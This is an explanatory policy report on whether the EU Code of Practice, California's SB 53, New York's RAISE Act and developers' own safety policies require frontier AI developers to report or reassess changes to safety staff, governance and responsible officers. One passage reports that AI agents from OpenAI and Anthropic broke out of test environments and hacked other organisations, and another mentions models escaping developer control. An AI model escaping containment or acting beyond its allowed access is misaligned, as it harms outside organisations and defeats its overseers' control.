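# Duties to report or reassess internal changes at frontier AI developers

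## What counts as an internal change, and what a duty to report one contains

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, write documents explaining how they keep severe risks from those models acceptable. These risks include a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Part of the explanation is technical, and part concerns people. A company might write that a particular team tests every new model for dangerous capabilities, and that a particular officer can stop a release if the results are bad. If the team then shrinks by half, or the officer resigns and is not replaced, a reader has less reason to trust the document, even though neither it nor the model has changed.

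Whether a frontier AI developer must report an internal change or redo its assessment depends on four sets of rules: the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the safety policies that developers write for themselves. All four deal mainly with models. It is less clear what they require when only the organisation behind the model changes. People also disagree about whether they should require anything in that case, since such duties could reach far into ordinary management.

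The two most important kinds of document are safety frameworks and safety cases. A safety framework is a developer's general account of how it assesses and limits severe risks. It is called a "Safety and Security Framework" in the Code and a "frontier AI framework" in the state laws. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that one system is safe enough for a particular use. The Code's nearest equivalent is the Model Report, in which a company explains to the regulator why a model's risks are acceptable and lists the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would fail (see the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*).

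### Staffing, governance and officers

An internal change is a change in a developer's safety staffing, safety governance or responsible officers, with no change to the model itself.

Staffing means how many people do the safety work, what they know and how much time they have for it. Headcount can be misleading because a team can lose capacity while keeping all its members, for instance if management lends half of them to a product launch. AI models can also take over some of the testing, so a smaller team with good automated tests may catch as much as a larger team did without them. The Code requires a Model Report to cover a model's use in overseeing and evaluating other models.

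Governance means who decides, who can overrule whom, and who reports to whom. It can change while the staff stays the same, for example when a board takes away a committee's power to block a release or a chief executive moves a team to a different department. Outsiders can often learn of departures from public profiles and farewell posts, but they are much less likely to learn of a change in a committee's terms of reference.

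The responsible officer is the person a law or policy makes answerable for carrying out the safety framework. At Anthropic this is the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees compliance with the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, as Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The officer's departure needs separate treatment from other staffing changes because the post may carry powers, such as signing off an assessment or halting a release, that pass to someone else or lapse when the holder leaves. A bare announcement that the officer has left does not show whether the company has appointed a permanent successor with the same authority, appointed a part-time stand-in, or left the post vacant.

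In a model change, by contrast, the developer trains the model further, connects it to new tools, or lets it use more computing power when it answers. Regulators have paid most attention to these changes. Both state laws, for example, require a new public transparency report when a developer releases a substantially modified version of an existing model. As a rough test, a change is internal if the same requests, with the same tools and filters in place, produce the same behaviour the day before the change and the day after.

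The test is less clear when staff are themselves a safeguard. Some developers may rely on human reviewers to read suspicious conversations and suspend dangerous users. Dismissing those reviewers immediately changes what a malicious user can get away with, even though the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, stay the same. Cutting a testing team does damage more slowly. The quality of the last assessment doesn't change, but the next one is worse, or errors in the last one go unnoticed.

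### The four instruments

The Code, dated July 10, 2025, is a voluntary way to comply with a binding law, the EU AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, which rely on the Code to show compliance. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one relevant to internal changes. The Act's obligations for general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, but providers have two more years to comply for models already on the market, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these obligations through its AI Office, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

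Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on September 29, 2025, with effect from January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The state's Attorney General can seek a civil penalty for breaches, as Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) notes. The statute's main duties fall on large frontier developers, meaning those that developed a model trained with more than 10^26 operations and whose group had revenue above $500 million in the preceding year, according to the copy of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

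New York's RAISE Act uses the same thresholds. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed the final, amended version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Large frontier developers must register by that date with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which has already opened registration, EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports. (Illinois has a law of its own, SB 315, which starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).)

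Developers' own policies are older than any of these. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and Williams and Freund count another 11 companies that had followed by early 2026. Such a policy is a promise that the company can rewrite, but it can still acquire legal force, because both state laws require a large frontier developer to comply with the safety framework it publishes under them. It therefore matters which document contains a commitment. Anthropic, for example, has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its statutory obligations, so a state may not be able to enforce a commitment that appears only in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

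### Four duties that are easy to confuse

People who argue that a developer should have to "report" the loss of its safety officer may mean any of four duties.

A publication duty requires a developer to make a document, or a change to it, public. Anyone can then read it, including journalists, customers and former staff, but no reader has to act on it. A published document may also leave out information that a private filing could include. Both state laws allow a developer to redact what it publishes where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, provided it describes the kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

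A notification duty requires a developer to tell a regulator, but not necessarily the public, that something has changed. Both state laws already have a similar confidential channel for a different subject. Large frontier developers send a state office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, every three months unless a different schedule applies. A regulator who receives a notice can ask questions and compare it with the company's earlier filings.

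A reassessment duty requires a company to redo or reopen a risk assessment because something has changed. The company can meet this duty without involving anyone outside it. If staff leave, for example, a company that properly reviews the risks and concludes that the remaining team is adequate has met the duty in full and may carry on.

Prior approval goes further, since the company cannot make the change until a regulator agrees. Some banking supervisors have this power over senior appointments. None of the four instruments requires prior approval for internal changes.

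A developer can meet one of these duties and neglect another. It might promptly publish a new organisation chart without asking whether its tests are still reliable, or it might carry out a thorough review and tell nobody. One duty can also trigger another, as when a reassessment leads to a revised document that the company must send to the regulator. But if the company reassesses and decides that nothing needs revising, the regulator may receive nothing.

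### The five parts of a duty

Any duty to publish, notify or reassess has five parts, and it is hard to enforce if any of them is vague or missing. Duties to report accidents and near-disasters illustrate these parts well because legislators have written them in detail. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident", which includes a loss of control of a model that causes death or injury.

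| Part | Question it settles | New York's duty to report an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What brings the duty into play? | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one has |
| Recipient | Who must hear of it? | The new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline | How soon? | 72 hours |
| Content | What must the developer provide? | The date, why the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model |
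| Consequence | What happens if the developer fails? | For a large frontier developer, a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one |

The reporting deadlines differ in both length and starting point, and the starting point may matter more, though comparisons of these laws tend to focus on length. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes New York's 72 hours as a marked departure from California's 15 days. The Code's deadlines range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 for serious harm to health or property. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident. New York's 72 hours can start earlier, once the developer has facts that would support a reasonable belief, so a company cannot extend the deadline by putting off its conclusion. The Code's periods run from the moment a signatory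 becomes aware that its model was involved.

The trigger matters even more for internal changes, because they involve no injury or stolen file that would make the event obvious. If the trigger does not cover the departure of a safety officer, the duty does not require the developer to report it, however short the deadline or heavy the fine. Drafters can choose from several kinds of trigger.

An event trigger names an occurrence, such as the sale of the company or a vacancy in a particular post. It is easy to apply and check, but it covers only the events its drafters thought of. A calendar trigger requires a review at fixed intervals, whatever has happened. It eventually covers any change, but possibly late. If a team loses half its members the week after an annual review, the loss may go unreviewed for almost a year.

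A document trigger applies when the developer alters a particular text. The more specific that text is, the more internal changes the trigger reaches. If a framework names a team of 40, the loss of 18 people makes it inaccurate, and the developer has to correct it or leave a false statement in place. If the framework refers only to "qualified staff", the same loss does not make it inaccurate. Developers largely decide how much detail to include, and a duty of this sort gives them some reason to include less.

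A belief trigger depends on what the developer has grounds to believe, for example that its risk assessment is no longer sound. It can cover changes that nobody foresaw, but it is also the easiest trigger to dispute afterwards, because an outsider has to reconstruct what the company knew and what a sensible person would have concluded from it. The Code relies mainly on belief triggers for revising safety frameworks and risk assessments, while the state laws rely on a document trigger for publishing framework changes. Both also have some kind of secondary calendar trigger.

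Most of these triggers contain the word "material", meaning important enough for the duty to apply. Instruments differ on who judges importance and by what test, but the developer nearly always judges first. The responsible officer or someone on the safety team would normally notice that an internal change is material and raise it, so when the change is that officer's departure, the company has lost the person most likely to point out that a duty applies.

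### Four example changes

An invented developer makes it possible to compare the instruments on equal terms. It meets the thresholds of both state laws, has signed the Code, and has one advanced model on the market, which stays the same throughout. It has published a safety framework. How much that framework says about the people concerned is an open variable, and some of the answers turn on it. Four things happen at this company, each independent of the others:

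- Change A: the executive responsible for the safety framework resigns, and the post is vacant for four months.
- Change B: the team that tests for dangerous capabilities falls from 40 people to 22 in six months.
- Change C: a safety committee that could block releases becomes advisory.
- Change D: the company renames the safety team and moves it under the head of product, and nobody leaves.

Change A has a definite date, and the company is certain to know about it. The vacancy is also temporary, and at four months it can begin and end between two annual reviews. A reviewer who looks only at the current situation would then find an officer in post both times.

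Change B has no single date because the team loses 45 percent of its members gradually, at about three people a month. No single resignation looks important enough to report, so whether a duty applies may depend on the period used to count departures. The reasons also matter, because the team may have automated half its work or may be skipping tests.

Change C removes only the committee's veto, while the people and their titles stay the same. If the committee never used the veto, management can argue that nothing of substance has changed. But release teams may have been more careful because the veto existed, and there would be little evidence of that in the committee's minutes.

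Change D could be trivial or serious, and the new organisation chart would look the same either way. Companies often rename teams, and a safety team closer to product decisions may have more influence over them. But the team's members now answer to an executive whose job is to ship products, and who may set their budget, priorities and promotions.

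## The EU Code: when a reorganisation must be reported to the AI Office

No measure in the Code requires a signatory to report a reorganisation as such. Signatories must keep their safety frameworks up to date and give the AI Office each new version, so the Office normally learns of a reorganisation only if it makes the framework out of date. Whether it does depends on how the company describes its organisation in the framework.

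*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out ten commitments, each divided into numbered measures. Commitment 8 covers who is responsible for managing systemic risk, the AI Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. A reorganisation falls under Commitment 8, but the duty to tell the AI Office about it is in Commitment 1, which covers the framework.

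### Four responsibilities and who may hold them

Measure 8.1 requires a signatory to define clear responsibilities for managing systemic risk at every level of the organisation. The four responsibilities are overseeing the company's risk processes, owning the risks (including managing the response to serious incidents), supporting and monitoring the risk work, and assuring the board or a similar body that the processes are adequate. The company can divide these among its supervisory board, executive management, operational teams and any internal or external auditors, as suits its structure.

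That leaves a lot of room, so the measure also describes one arrangement that earns a presumption of compliance.

| Responsibility | Who holds it under the presumption |
|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the supervisory board, such as a risk or audit committee, or another suitable independent body |
| Ownership | Executives who also run the activities that may create the risk, such as the head of research or head of product, with operational managers under them |
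| Support and monitoring | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research, product or another core activity that may create the risk |
| Assurance | A suitable party, such as a head of internal audit, with an internal audit function or equivalent in support |

The bar on combining monitoring with research or product is the most concrete organisational rule in the Code. To qualify for the presumption, a company may let its head of product own the risks of its models, but someone else has to monitor them, which expressly includes conducting risk assessments. The measure itself does not impose this bar, so a company can combine the two jobs and try to show in some other way that its responsibilities are clear. It has no separate duty to tell the AI Office that it has given up the presumption. The bar applies to the executive, not to staff, so a company could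 keep an independent chief risk officer while the people who run the tests report to the head of product.

Measure 8.2 requires a signatory to ensure that its management bodies oversee the resources given to the people with these responsibilities, and that those resources are appropriate to the risks. The measure lists staff, money, access to information and knowledge, and computing power, so it covers a testing team that keeps all its members but loses its computing budget. But it sets no minimum for any of the four, and the company is the first to judge what is appropriate.

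Measure 8.3 calls for a "healthy risk culture" and gives examples of indicators of one. Two are that staff who assess risks are independent enough to reach an unbiased view, and that the company does not retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks. Because these are only indicators, it would be hard to show that a single reorganisation had breached the measure.

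### How a change reaches the AI Office

Measure 1.1(3) requires the framework to describe how the company allocates responsibility for assessing and mitigating systemic risk. Under Measure 1.3, the company updates the framework "as appropriate" to keep this information current. Each update needs a changelog that explains how and why the text has changed, with a version number and a date. Under Measure 1.4, the company must give the AI Office access to the unredacted update within five business days of confirming it.

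Suppose a company's framework assigns the monitoring of systemic risk to the chief risk officer, and the company abolishes that post and reassigns the work to its general counsel. The framework is now out of date, so the company has to write a new version, explain the change in the changelog, obtain its internal approvals and give the AI Office access. The AI Office gets the full text and a reason for the change, which is more than a bare notice of the officer's departure would contain.

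The five-day deadline starts only when the company approves the new wording, which may be long after the general counsel took over. Under the chapter's glossary, a framework is confirmed once the text "has received required approvals under the applicable governance procedures", and those procedures are the company's own. The Code requires a company to confirm its first framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a model with systemic risk, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. It sets no such deadline for later versions, so a company could report a January reorganisation to the AI Office in June without breaching Measure 1.4. The exception is an update that follows a formal assessment of the framework, which has its own triggers; that update must be made "without undue delay".

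If the reorganisation mattered, the company would probably have breached Measure 1.3. A description that has been wrong for five months is not up to date, and "as appropriate" does not let the company update it whenever it likes, because the glossary ties "appropriate" to what is suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. But the AI Office would first have to notice the delay, and the changelog need not show when the reorganisation took place, since its date is most naturally read as the date of the new version.

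Approval may also depend on someone who has left. If the safety executive has to sign every new version and that post is empty, nobody can approve the update that would report the vacancy. A careful company would appoint a deputy in advance. Measure 1.1(4) helps a little because it requires the framework to explain how the company decides that an update is confirmed, so the AI Office can see whether the procedure depends on one person.

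The Code leaves room for argument about how much detail the framework needs. Measure 1.1 calls for a "high-level description" of the company's risk processes and measures in general. The allocation of responsibility appears in a separate list, where the drafters used "high-level" for only one item, the mitigations needed at each tier of risk. The AI Office could therefore reasonably expect more detail about who is responsible for what. A recital also calls for interpreting the chapter in light of its purpose, which weighs against a description so general that no reorganisation could make it inaccurate. Even on a strict reading, though, a company can describe posts, committees and reporting lines without naming anyone, and that description would stay accurate however many people resigned.

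Cuts in resources are even harder to catch. Measure 1.1(3) covers the allocation of responsibility, not of people or money, and Measure 8.2 has no reporting step. The framework may still cover resources, because it has to describe in general terms how the company adheres to the whole chapter. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used the Code to write a template, which has a section on allocating appropriate resources. But a company could simply promise in that section that its board will review the safety budget every year, and the promise would still be true after the board had halved the budget.

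Measure 7.3 requires the Model Report to describe the access and other resources that internal evaluation teams had when they assessed the model. This doesn't require the company to tell the AI Office if the teams later lose some of those resources, unless the loss is serious enough to require an update of the report.

### Records and public summaries

A change that never appears in a new framework may still leave a record. Measure 10.1 requires a signatory to keep certain documents ready in case the AI Office requests them. Most are technical, covering the model's architecture, its integration into AI systems, the evaluations and the safety mitigations, and the company must retain these for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. It must also keep track of the "key decisions" that form part of its risk assessment and mitigation. The glossary counts governance as a kind of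 mitigation, so a board decision to take away a committee's veto should qualify. The measure sets no separate retention period for records of these decisions and doesn't require the company to store them in one place. The company doesn't have to send any of this material to the AI Office unless asked.

The public is likely to see less, because under Measure 10.2 a signatory publishes a summary of its framework, and of updates to it, only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. It can remove sensitive commercial information, and it need not publish a framework summary if all its models qualify as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, criticised these conditions for significantly reducing outside scrutiny of companies' safety practices. The criticism is strong for internal changes, because former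 employees are often best placed to spot an outdated description of who is in charge, and they can't correct it if they can't see the document.

Earlier drafts of the Code are a poor guide to whether the drafters meant to leave these gaps. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) cautions that the drafters might not yet have addressed passages they left unchanged, and they presented the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) as the basis for one more round of changes. They received more than 1,600 written submissions over the whole process, according to the European Commission, so wording could change for many reasons. The next opportunity to add a clearer rule is the AI Office's review of the Code. The European Commission's *General FAQ* promises a review at least every two years, so the first would be due by mid-2027. Signatories would have to sign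 the revised text for it to apply to them.

### Which companies have signed

In late 2026, the European Commission lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only this chapter. An earlier version of the list had 28 names, but no frontier developer has left the list since. Meta, which announced in 2025 that it would not sign, is absent, as are Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

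Signing this chapter matters only for a company whose model carries systemic risk. The Act presumes systemic risk if training the model took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the two state laws. In their statement on the Future of Life Institute site, the drafting chairs assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to meet these obligations.

A company that does not sign the Code must still comply with the Act. It must report its safety measures to the AI Office and explain why they are sufficient, for instance with a gap analysis that compares them with the Code. Meta might therefore have to explain how it allocates responsibility for systemic risk, but it has not committed to submitting a new framework within five business days of approving it. The European Commission warns that non-signatories may face more requests for information and for access to their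 models. A signatory can leave the Code at any time and would then be in the same position.

### What the AI Office can do, and what it has done so far

The European Commission says the Code "does not impose obligations", so missing the five-day deadline is not an offence in itself. To fine a company for its handling of a reorganisation, the Commission would have to show a breach of the Act. The relevant article, Article 55, requires providers to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep their models secure, but it does not require them to notify anyone of a change in officers or teams. An outdated framework would be evidence that a company was not managing its risks properly, though the strength of that evidence would depend on what had changed.

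The AI Office has stronger powers when it requests information. The European Commission's *Article 91* lets the Commission demand the documents that a provider has drawn up under the Act and "any additional information" necessary to assess compliance. That could include an organisation chart, the number of people on a testing team or a committee's terms of reference. Each request sets a deadline, and under the European Commission's *Article 101* a provider that fails to answer properly faces the same maximum fine as one that breaches the Act. A company that didn't report a vacancy might have broken no rule, but it could be fined for giving a misleading answer if the AI Office asked who held the post.

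The AI Office still has to know when to ask. People who work with providers can report possible violations through a confidential whistleblower tool, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The drafting chairs called for such a channel when the final Code came out in July 2025. The tool suits clear breaches better than internal changes, because an employee who sees a safety team shrink can't easily tell whether the company has broken a rule.

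The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

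In October the Commission wrote again to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken out of test environments over the summer and hacked other organisations. It asked, among other things, how the two companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). A full answer might well describe new teams or officers, so this is the closest the Commission is known to have come to asking about internal changes. None of the reported questions is about a departure or a reorganisation by itself.

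In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Formal investigations could open that month or in January, according to Bloomberg reporting that Stanciuc summarises in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). How far the Act applies is unclear, because it exempts research and the incidents happened during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raises this doubt. The Act's scope matters for internal changes too, since safety teams do much of their work before a model is on the market.

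Even with its powers settled, the AI Office would depend heavily on what companies tell it. The Future Society and other groups argued in an open letter, which Uuk describes, that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations and that the EU should build the capacity to verify them.

### The four example changes

In change A, the executive responsible for the framework resigns and the post stays empty for four months. If the framework names her, it becomes inaccurate the day she leaves, and the company has to update it and send the AI Office the new version. If it names only the post, the company can argue that the description is still accurate because the responsibility belongs to the post even when it is vacant. But the presumption under Measure 8.1 requires an actual executive to hold the monitoring role, so the company would have to show that the responsibility was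 clear in some other way. Giving her duties to the head of research in the meantime would change the allocation of responsibility, which the framework should reflect, and the company would also lose the presumption. But with a successor due in a few months, the company might well decide that an update could wait, and the vacancy could be over by the time it approved one.

The company will probably not notify the AI Office of Change B, the fall from 40 testers to 22, because nobody's responsibilities have changed and Measure 8.2 requires only that management bodies oversee the team's resources and keep them appropriate. The AI Office would receive an updated framework if the old one had stated the size of the team. Otherwise it might learn of the reduction from the next Model Report, or by asking. A decision to cut 18 jobs is a key decision, and the company should be able to produce a record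 of it on request. But if 18 people resign one by one and management never replaces them, there may be no decision to record.

Change C, in which the committee loses its veto, is the strongest case for notification because it changes who decides. If the framework gives the committee the power to approve or block releases, the company must correct the framework and explain in the changelog why it removed that power. If the framework says only that the committee "reviews" or "oversees" releases, the company need not correct it, because both words fit an advisory body equally well. The change is also compatible with the presumption, which calls for a committee that oversees risk management but does not require it to have a veto. The AI Office might then find out only at the next release, when the company has to describe in the Model Report how it decided to proceed.

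For change D, the new name matters only if the framework uses the old one, in which case the company should correct the framework. Moving the team under the head of product is more serious, and the effect depends on whether responsibility for monitoring moves too. If the head of product takes over that responsibility, the company loses the presumption and has to rewrite its description of who does what. If a chief risk officer formally keeps the responsibility while the testers take their instructions, budgets and promotions from the head of product, the framework can stay as it is and the AI Office receives nothing.

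## The EU Code: when an internal change reopens the risk assessment

A signatory that reorganises can send the AI Office a corrected framework without assessing whether the reorganisation has made its models less safe. Two reassessment duties in the Code address that question. Measure 1.3 requires the company to review its safety framework (a "Framework assessment"), and Measure 7.6 requires it to update a model's Model Report and the underlying risk assessment. Neither measure mentions staff, officers or committees, so an internal change triggers these duties only if it meets the general tests the Code sets for each (Samwald et al.).

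| Part | Framework assessment | Model Report update |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined, or will undermine, the framework's adequacy or the company's adherence to it; otherwise every 12 months | Reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification for accepting the model's risks; otherwise every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions |
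| Recipient | Nobody outside the company, unless the framework changes | The AI Office |
| Deadline | None for an early assessment; any resulting framework update must follow "without undue delay" | A "reasonable amount of time" after the company becomes aware of the grounds, then normally five business days to give access |
| Content | Whether the framework suits the risks and whether the company has followed it | A revised report based on a full risk assessment, with a changelog |
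| Consequence | No separate fine, though a failure is evidence of poor risk management under the AI Act | The same, and the company may have to restrict or withdraw the model if its risks are no longer acceptable |

A Framework assessment covers the company's general method. Only a Model Report update reopens the company's judgement on an individual model. Both duties depend on the word "materially", which the Code's glossary does not define.

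### Reviewing the framework

Measure 1.3 gives three examples of reasonable grounds for an early review:

- The company will materially change how it develops models, and can reasonably foresee that this will make the risks of at least one model unacceptable.
- A serious incident or near miss has occurred with one of its models or a similar one, and probably indicates that a model's risks are unacceptable.
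- The risks from at least one model have changed materially or are likely to, for instance because safety or security mitigations have become less effective or the model has developed new capabilities.

A company that had just lost half its testers could point out that all three examples concern models, incidents or risks. The third example particularly helps its case, because it names safety and security mitigations but omits governance, which the glossary also counts as a mitigation. The drafters can hardly have forgotten governance, because one of their working groups was called "Governance risk mitigation for systemic risk", according to Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. On this reading, they left it out on purpose.

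The word "examples" supports a broader reading because it means that other grounds can count. The trigger itself supports that reading more strongly, because it covers both the framework's adequacy and the company's adherence to it. All three examples describe a framework that may no longer be good enough for the risks, and none describes a company that cannot follow a good framework. If the duty were limited to the examples, the reference to adherence would have almost no effect. A team too small to run the tests that the framework promises is an obvious case of an adherence problem.

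The recitals also favour the broader reading. One says that the chapter should be interpreted in light of its purpose, and another recognises the importance of continuously assessing whether mitigations work. A third gives some support to the narrower reading by saying that the level of scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk, but it does not exempt any type of change.

The broader reading is more convincing when an internal change leaves a company unable to do what it promised in its framework. It is less convincing when the company can still keep every promise and the change only makes good judgement less likely, such as when testers start reporting to an executive responsible for releasing a product.

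Some staff cuts fit even the narrow reading, because the people are part of a safety or security mitigation. Appendix 4.5 calls for a security team that monitors alerts and responds to breaches, so disbanding that team would make a company's security mitigations less effective. The same applies to human reviewers who help monitor what users ask a model to do, since Measure 5.1 lists monitoring inputs and outputs as a safety mitigation. The Code covers both groups more clearly than it covers the staff who test models.

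The adherence limb also depends on what the company has promised. Suppose its framework requires a full set of biological and cyber tests before every major release, and three releases are due this year. If the remaining staff can fully test only two, the company has reasonable grounds to believe that it will break its commitment. Measure 1.3 covers expected breaches as well as past ones, so the company should carry out the assessment before it misses the tests. If the company has promised only "appropriate evaluations", it can decide that fewer tests are appropriate and carry on.

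The assessment has two parts. For adequacy, the company considers whether its processes suit the risks, taking into account how it expects to develop and release models over the next 12 months. For adherence, it lists any failures to follow the framework since the last assessment, the reasons for them, and any measures needed to avoid more. If it sees a risk of future failures, it must write a remediation plan, which would be the natural place to commit to filling a vacancy or rebuilding a team.

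The review covers the whole period, so it can identify problems that have already ended. Suppose an officer's post was vacant for four months and nobody signed off a risk assessment that the framework required the officer to sign. The next assessment must record the failure and its cause, even if a successor has arrived. The vacancy leaves no failure to record if nothing needed signing in those months.

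Measure 1.4 requires companies to share new versions of the framework with the AI Office, but not the assessment or the remediation plan. If a company finds a serious staffing problem and decides to hire more people without changing the framework, it does not have to report the finding unless the AI Office asks.

### Reopening the judgement on a model

Measure 7.6 requires a company to update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the report's justification for accepting a model's risks no longer holds. Examples include changes in the model's capabilities or use, serious incidents, and developments that cast doubt on the tests. The last example also covers "other reasons" to think that the risk assessment is materially inaccurate.

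A resignation could trigger that catch-all, though usually because of what the person says when leaving. If the head of testing tells the board she is resigning because managers cut the tests short, the company has a reason to doubt the results. It would learn nothing about its last assessment if she left for a better-paid job.

Companies may be slow to notice internal grounds of this kind because they rely partly on post-market monitoring to learn when a Model Report needs updating. Measure 3.5 focuses that monitoring on the model's capabilities, behaviour and effects. Its suggested methods include user feedback, bug bounties and searches of public forums, none of which would reveal that a safety team had lost its best people.

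Once the duty applies, Measure 1.2 requires a full assessment in four steps. The company identifies the model's systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds mitigations and repeats the steps. It does not have to redo any part of the earlier assessment that is still appropriate, which after an internal change could be most of it. The model is the same, so the old tests should produce the same scores. The company would instead need to check whether the assumptions surrounding those scores still hold, for example that it investigates suspicious accounts as quickly as the report describes.

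Under Measure 4.2, a company may proceed only if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must take steps that can include restricting or withdrawing the model, so losing a team could in principle take a product off the market. In practice, the company can more easily argue that its safety margin is wide enough to cover the loss, because Measure 4.1 already requires a margin that allows for flawed tests and for mitigations that fail.

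A company that deliberately changes a model must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. But if it changes its organisation, for example by dissolving a team, it can make the change first and then take a "reasonable amount of time" to work out whether the model is still safe enough.

### A trigger that the company writes itself

Measure 7.2(2) requires every Model Report to list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The first example in Measure 7.6 is that one of these conditions has occurred. Listing the conditions in advance can avoid most arguments about which changes count.

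A company could use the list to name an internal change, for example by writing that the justification fails if fewer than 30 qualified people are available to investigate misuse, or if the safety committee can no longer block a release. That would replace a vague trigger based on belief with an event that the AI Office could check. The company would also find it very hard to argue later that the event was immaterial, because it had already said that its reasoning depended on it.

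For some models, the list arguably has to include conditions like these. People resign from every company, so the loss of key staff is reasonably foreseeable, and if the justification depends on those staff, a report that omits their loss is incomplete. Whether it depends on them is partly determined by how the company argues. A justification based on test results showing that a model cannot give useful help with a biological weapon still holds if staff leave. But if the model can give such help, the justification has to rest on safeguards, and many safeguards need people to run them.

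No published Model Report is known to list the loss of a team or an officer as one of these conditions. This is weak evidence about what companies have told the AI Office, because the Office receives the full reports in confidence and the public summaries need not include the conditions.

### Resources for the people who run the tests

Appendix 3.4 is the closest the Code comes to a staffing standard. Evaluation teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk in question. Examples of suitable qualifications include a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, the design of a recognised evaluation method, or three years of work in a relevant field. Teams must also have adequate model access, information, computing power and engineering support. Where appropriate, model access includes the version with the fewest safety mitigations.

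The appendix gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate testing time for most risks and methods, but it sets no minimum number of testers and requires only "adequate staffing". A drop from 40 testers to 22 is therefore not a breach in itself, but if the smaller team had only a week to test a new model, the company would have to justify the short testing time.

Appendix 3.4 sets standards only for the tests in a full risk assessment. Measure 1.2 expressly exempts the lighter tests that companies run between full assessments. A company could therefore let its evaluation team shrink after a release and rebuild it in time for the next one without breaching the appendix, though Commitment 8's general duty on resources would still apply in the meantime.

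Measure 7.3(1)(g) requires a Model Report to describe the evaluation teams' resources, and an updated report must update that description. The AI Office could therefore compare two reports and see that a team had shrunk, but only if the company gave comparable details in both, and the measure does not require it to state a headcount.

The six-monthly update would otherwise give the AI Office a new description of the teams twice a year, but a company may skip it if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report. Propensities are a model's behavioural tendencies, and affordances are roughly what its setup allows it to do, such as which tools it can use. An internal change by definition does not alter the model, so a company whose only change is internal will usually qualify for this exception. A company may also skip the update if it will release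 a more capable model within a month, or if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model for every risk.

Appendix 1.3.3 supports an argument for limiting the first exception. It lists the "level of human oversight" and poor infrastructure security under the heading of affordances and other sources of risk. If a company removed the people who supervised a model's work, the AI Office could argue that the model's affordances had changed. But the appendix doesn't sort the items under that heading into affordances and other sources, so the company could equally argue that oversight is one of the other sources. In any case, developers often give their leading models new tools, which may itself make the update due.

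### How the rule for high-risk systems differs

Elsewhere, the AI Act does require some providers to report internal changes to an outside body, which decides what happens next. The rule covers some high-risk AI systems, a category for sensitive uses such as identifying people by their faces. Providers of these systems need a quality management system, a documented set of policies and procedures for meeting the Act's requirements. In some cases, a notified body, an organisation designated to check compliance, must examine and approve these policies and procedures.

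The European Commission's *Annex VII* requires the provider to tell the notified body about "any intended change" to the approved quality management system. The notified body examines the proposed change and decides whether the modified system still meets the requirements or needs to be reassessed. It must give the provider its decision and the reasons for it.

The European Commission's *Article 17* requires a provider's quality management system to include resource management and an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of management and other staff. VDE, a German engineering association, reads resource management as requiring adequate personnel as well as technical resources. If a committee's veto was part of the approved system, the provider would therefore have to tell the notified body before removing it.

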